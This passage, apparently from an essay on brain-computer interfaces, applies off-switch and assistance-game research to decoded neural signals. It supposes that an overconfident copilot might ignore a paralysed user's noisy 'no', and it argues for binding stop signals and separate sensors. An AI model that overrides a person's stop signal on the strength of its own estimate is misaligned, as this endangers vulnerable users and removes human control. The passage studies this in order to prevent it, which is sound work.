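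Decoding errors differ from the human errors that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model, which mostly happen when little is at stake and almost never allow a disaster. A decoder that misreads 10% of answers may be just as likely to misread a user who is trying to stop a wheelchair at the top of the stairs as one who is refusing a biscuit.

If the machine is certain, *σ* is zero and waiting for an error-prone person has no advantage. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in its own version of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. But a copilot that is confident and wrong would also calculate that it should ignore a paralysed adult whose "no" comes through a noisy decoder. A designer can prevent this by making the stop signal binding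 whatever the software estimates and, where possible, by giving that signal a separate sensor.

A decoded signal is also harder to interpret when the person and the machine know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases in which each can see things the other can't. If the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine always has reason to defer. When the person knows only some of it, giving them more information can make the machine defer less. For example, a robot's camera may show that a cup is cracked, while only the user knows that the cup is for dry pasta. The robot can't tell from a decoded "no" whether the user has seen the crack.

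### Behaviour and activity before the filter

In an assistance game, software normally learns from behaviour, which the person has already filtered. By the time someone sends a message, they have usually discarded the other replies they considered, but neural activity recorded earlier still contains them. Suppose a man thinks of an angry answer to his boss ten times in one evening and never sends it. Software that learns from his behaviour would infer that he prefers not to send it, whereas software that treated each decoded thought as a choice would count ten requests to send it.

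People's actions don't always reflect what they care about. The addict in Harry Frankfurt's example acts on a desire he rejects, and a shy person may hold back something they would be glad to have said. Brain activity from before a person decides whether to act might therefore contain evidence of what they care about. But using that evidence would require estimating how likely the activity is when the person wants the action and when they don't. It could occur in both cases, since someone may rehearse an angry answer precisely because they have decided not to give it.

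*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an AI assistant that learns from behaviour and can help a player in the building game Minecraft even when the player could have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is a strong result for inferring goals, but the player's moves in the game are all actions, whereas a decoder that runs all day also has to deal with brain activity that isn't meant as an action.

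The joystick copilot that Fu and colleagues tested in 2026 acted on inferred permission, and users had to steer away from help they didn't want. This works with a joystick because steering away is deliberate, but BCI software may interpret idle brain activity as agreement.

Asking for clarification is also easier for an assistant that receives typed text than for a BCI. The assistant can ask which file the user meant and read the typed answer, but a BCI user's answer may have to pass through the same decoder that caused the confusion. *The Oversight Game* deals with the related question of when a machine should call on a person who can check only some of its actions. A paralysed user who tires easily may be able to check very few.

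People can also adjust their behaviour to teach a machine what they want. Someone who sees a robot heading for the wrong cup can exaggerate their own movement towards the right one. Users can do the same with deliberate brain commands, but not with thoughts that arise by themselves. Software that learns a user's goals could therefore learn only from actions the user has attempted and confirmed, much as Harrell's speech decoder retrains only on sentences he has approved. It would learn more slowly and would miss wishes the user never acts on.
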